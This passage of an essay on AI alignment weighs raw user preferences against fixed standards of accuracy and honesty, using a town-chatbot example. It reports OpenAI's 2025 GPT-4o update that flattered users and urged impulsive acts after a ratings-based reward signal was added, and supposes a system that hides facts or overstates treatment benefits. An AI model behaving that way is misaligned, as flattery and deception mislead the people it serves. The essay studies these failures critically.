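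Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some supporting evidence when they checked 50 of the PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. One user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it does show that someone who asks for truth can still prefer an inaccurate answer.

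OpenAI provided a much larger example on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened its primary signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials liked it.

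Some invented scores show how adding users' ratings as an extra signal can change which answer a system favors. Suppose the primary signal gives an accurate answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If engineers multiply the ratings by a weight w and add them to the primary score, the accurate answer gets 8 + 5w and the flattering one 6 + 9w. The flattering answer wins if w is above 0.5, so the engineers' choice of w determines the result even though users supplied the ratings.

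The episode is good evidence against relying on approval of single answers, but weaker evidence against counting raw preferences, because the complaints about the update were raw preferences too. So were the requests for truth in PRISM, which people wrote without much reflection. People want to hear that they are right, but they also want a system that tells them when they are wrong. A thumbs-up button mostly records the first wish. A developer could record the second by holding a vote on whether the chatbot should correct mistakes. That vote would still count raw preferences, so the developer would not have to estimate what anyone would want on reflection.

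Kazeev and Phan also argue that openly stated preferences can be bad, and that an AI system that adopts bad preferences will help keep bad institutions in place. They report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but this isn't evidence of a preference, since someone who hates the practice could say the same. Their stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and that majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A developer that simply followed local majorities would have to build such views into its systems. Christiano would limit majorities in politics for similar reasons.

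### Who sets the minimum standards

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no preference can override. The system should aim to be competent, which they judge by results, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, they welcome variety. A system can adapt to local languages and customs, and present a range of views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

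The limits apply even when breaking them would help the user. A system trained only on results might learn to overstate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it, or to hide facts so that someone gives up a hopeless business plan. Kazeev and Phan rule this out because they treat honesty as a limit on pursuing good results, rather than weighing it against those results. Shiffrin and Quong could agree, since lying to patients for their own good takes a decision away from them.

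The floor also restricts what the system may do without changing whose opinions count. Ruth's vote still counts in full if the chatbot tells her where the revenue goes. Defenders of raw preferences therefore have no reason to reject accuracy, because believing that the town should count what people want does not commit them to deciding facts by vote.

Critics may object that the public did not choose these standards. Kazeev and Phan answer that they value democratic legitimacy and support open public procedures, but that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad rules, as when majorities have endorsed discrimination. They add that written standards are easier to see and challenge than values hidden in ratings, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company's budget covered. This is a good answer to someone who thinks RLHF is already democratic,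 but it does not show that a developer may set the standards alone.

Kazeev and Phan's main defence is that each standard can be checked against something other than opinion. People can check a claim's accuracy against the facts and judge the competence of advice by its results. Engineers can check a system's honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. The test of lawfulness is whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing these benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition, but they think AI developers have already accepted them in practice.

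The benchmarks remove some questions from politics, such as where the town's revenue will go, but leave others open. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, and that people may legitimately differ where the goal is contested, but someone has to decide which goals are contested. They also admit that complete honesty is unrealistic, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Their compromise is a system that helps with the pitch but will not invent a customer's testimonial. How strictly to enforce honesty then depends on someone's judgement, probably a developer's, about what users will tolerate.

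The standards also seem to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan intend. Kazeev and Phan place a value above the floor if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and a system can adopt either side without breaking the standards. Advice to marry within one's caste could pass that test, since it need not contain a false claim or break a law, but they say a system should not endorse caste segregation. They can exclude such advice by adding a principle of equal treatment, and they would have a good case for it, but that principle is a moral judgement, not a measurement. Laws against homosexuality raise the same difficulty, because officials can apply an unjust law predictably.

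Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the standards with reasons, and to let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the standards in practice, so no new institution is needed. Their proposal would let people see the standards and object to them, but not reverse them, because nothing would oblige a developer to accept an objection.

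The council could give residents that power by publishing the chatbot's standards and putting the contested ones to a vote. Nobody needs to vote on where the revenue goes, and the chatbot should tell Ruth if she asks. The residents can decide whether it should raise the subject when she has only asked for the car park's opening hours.
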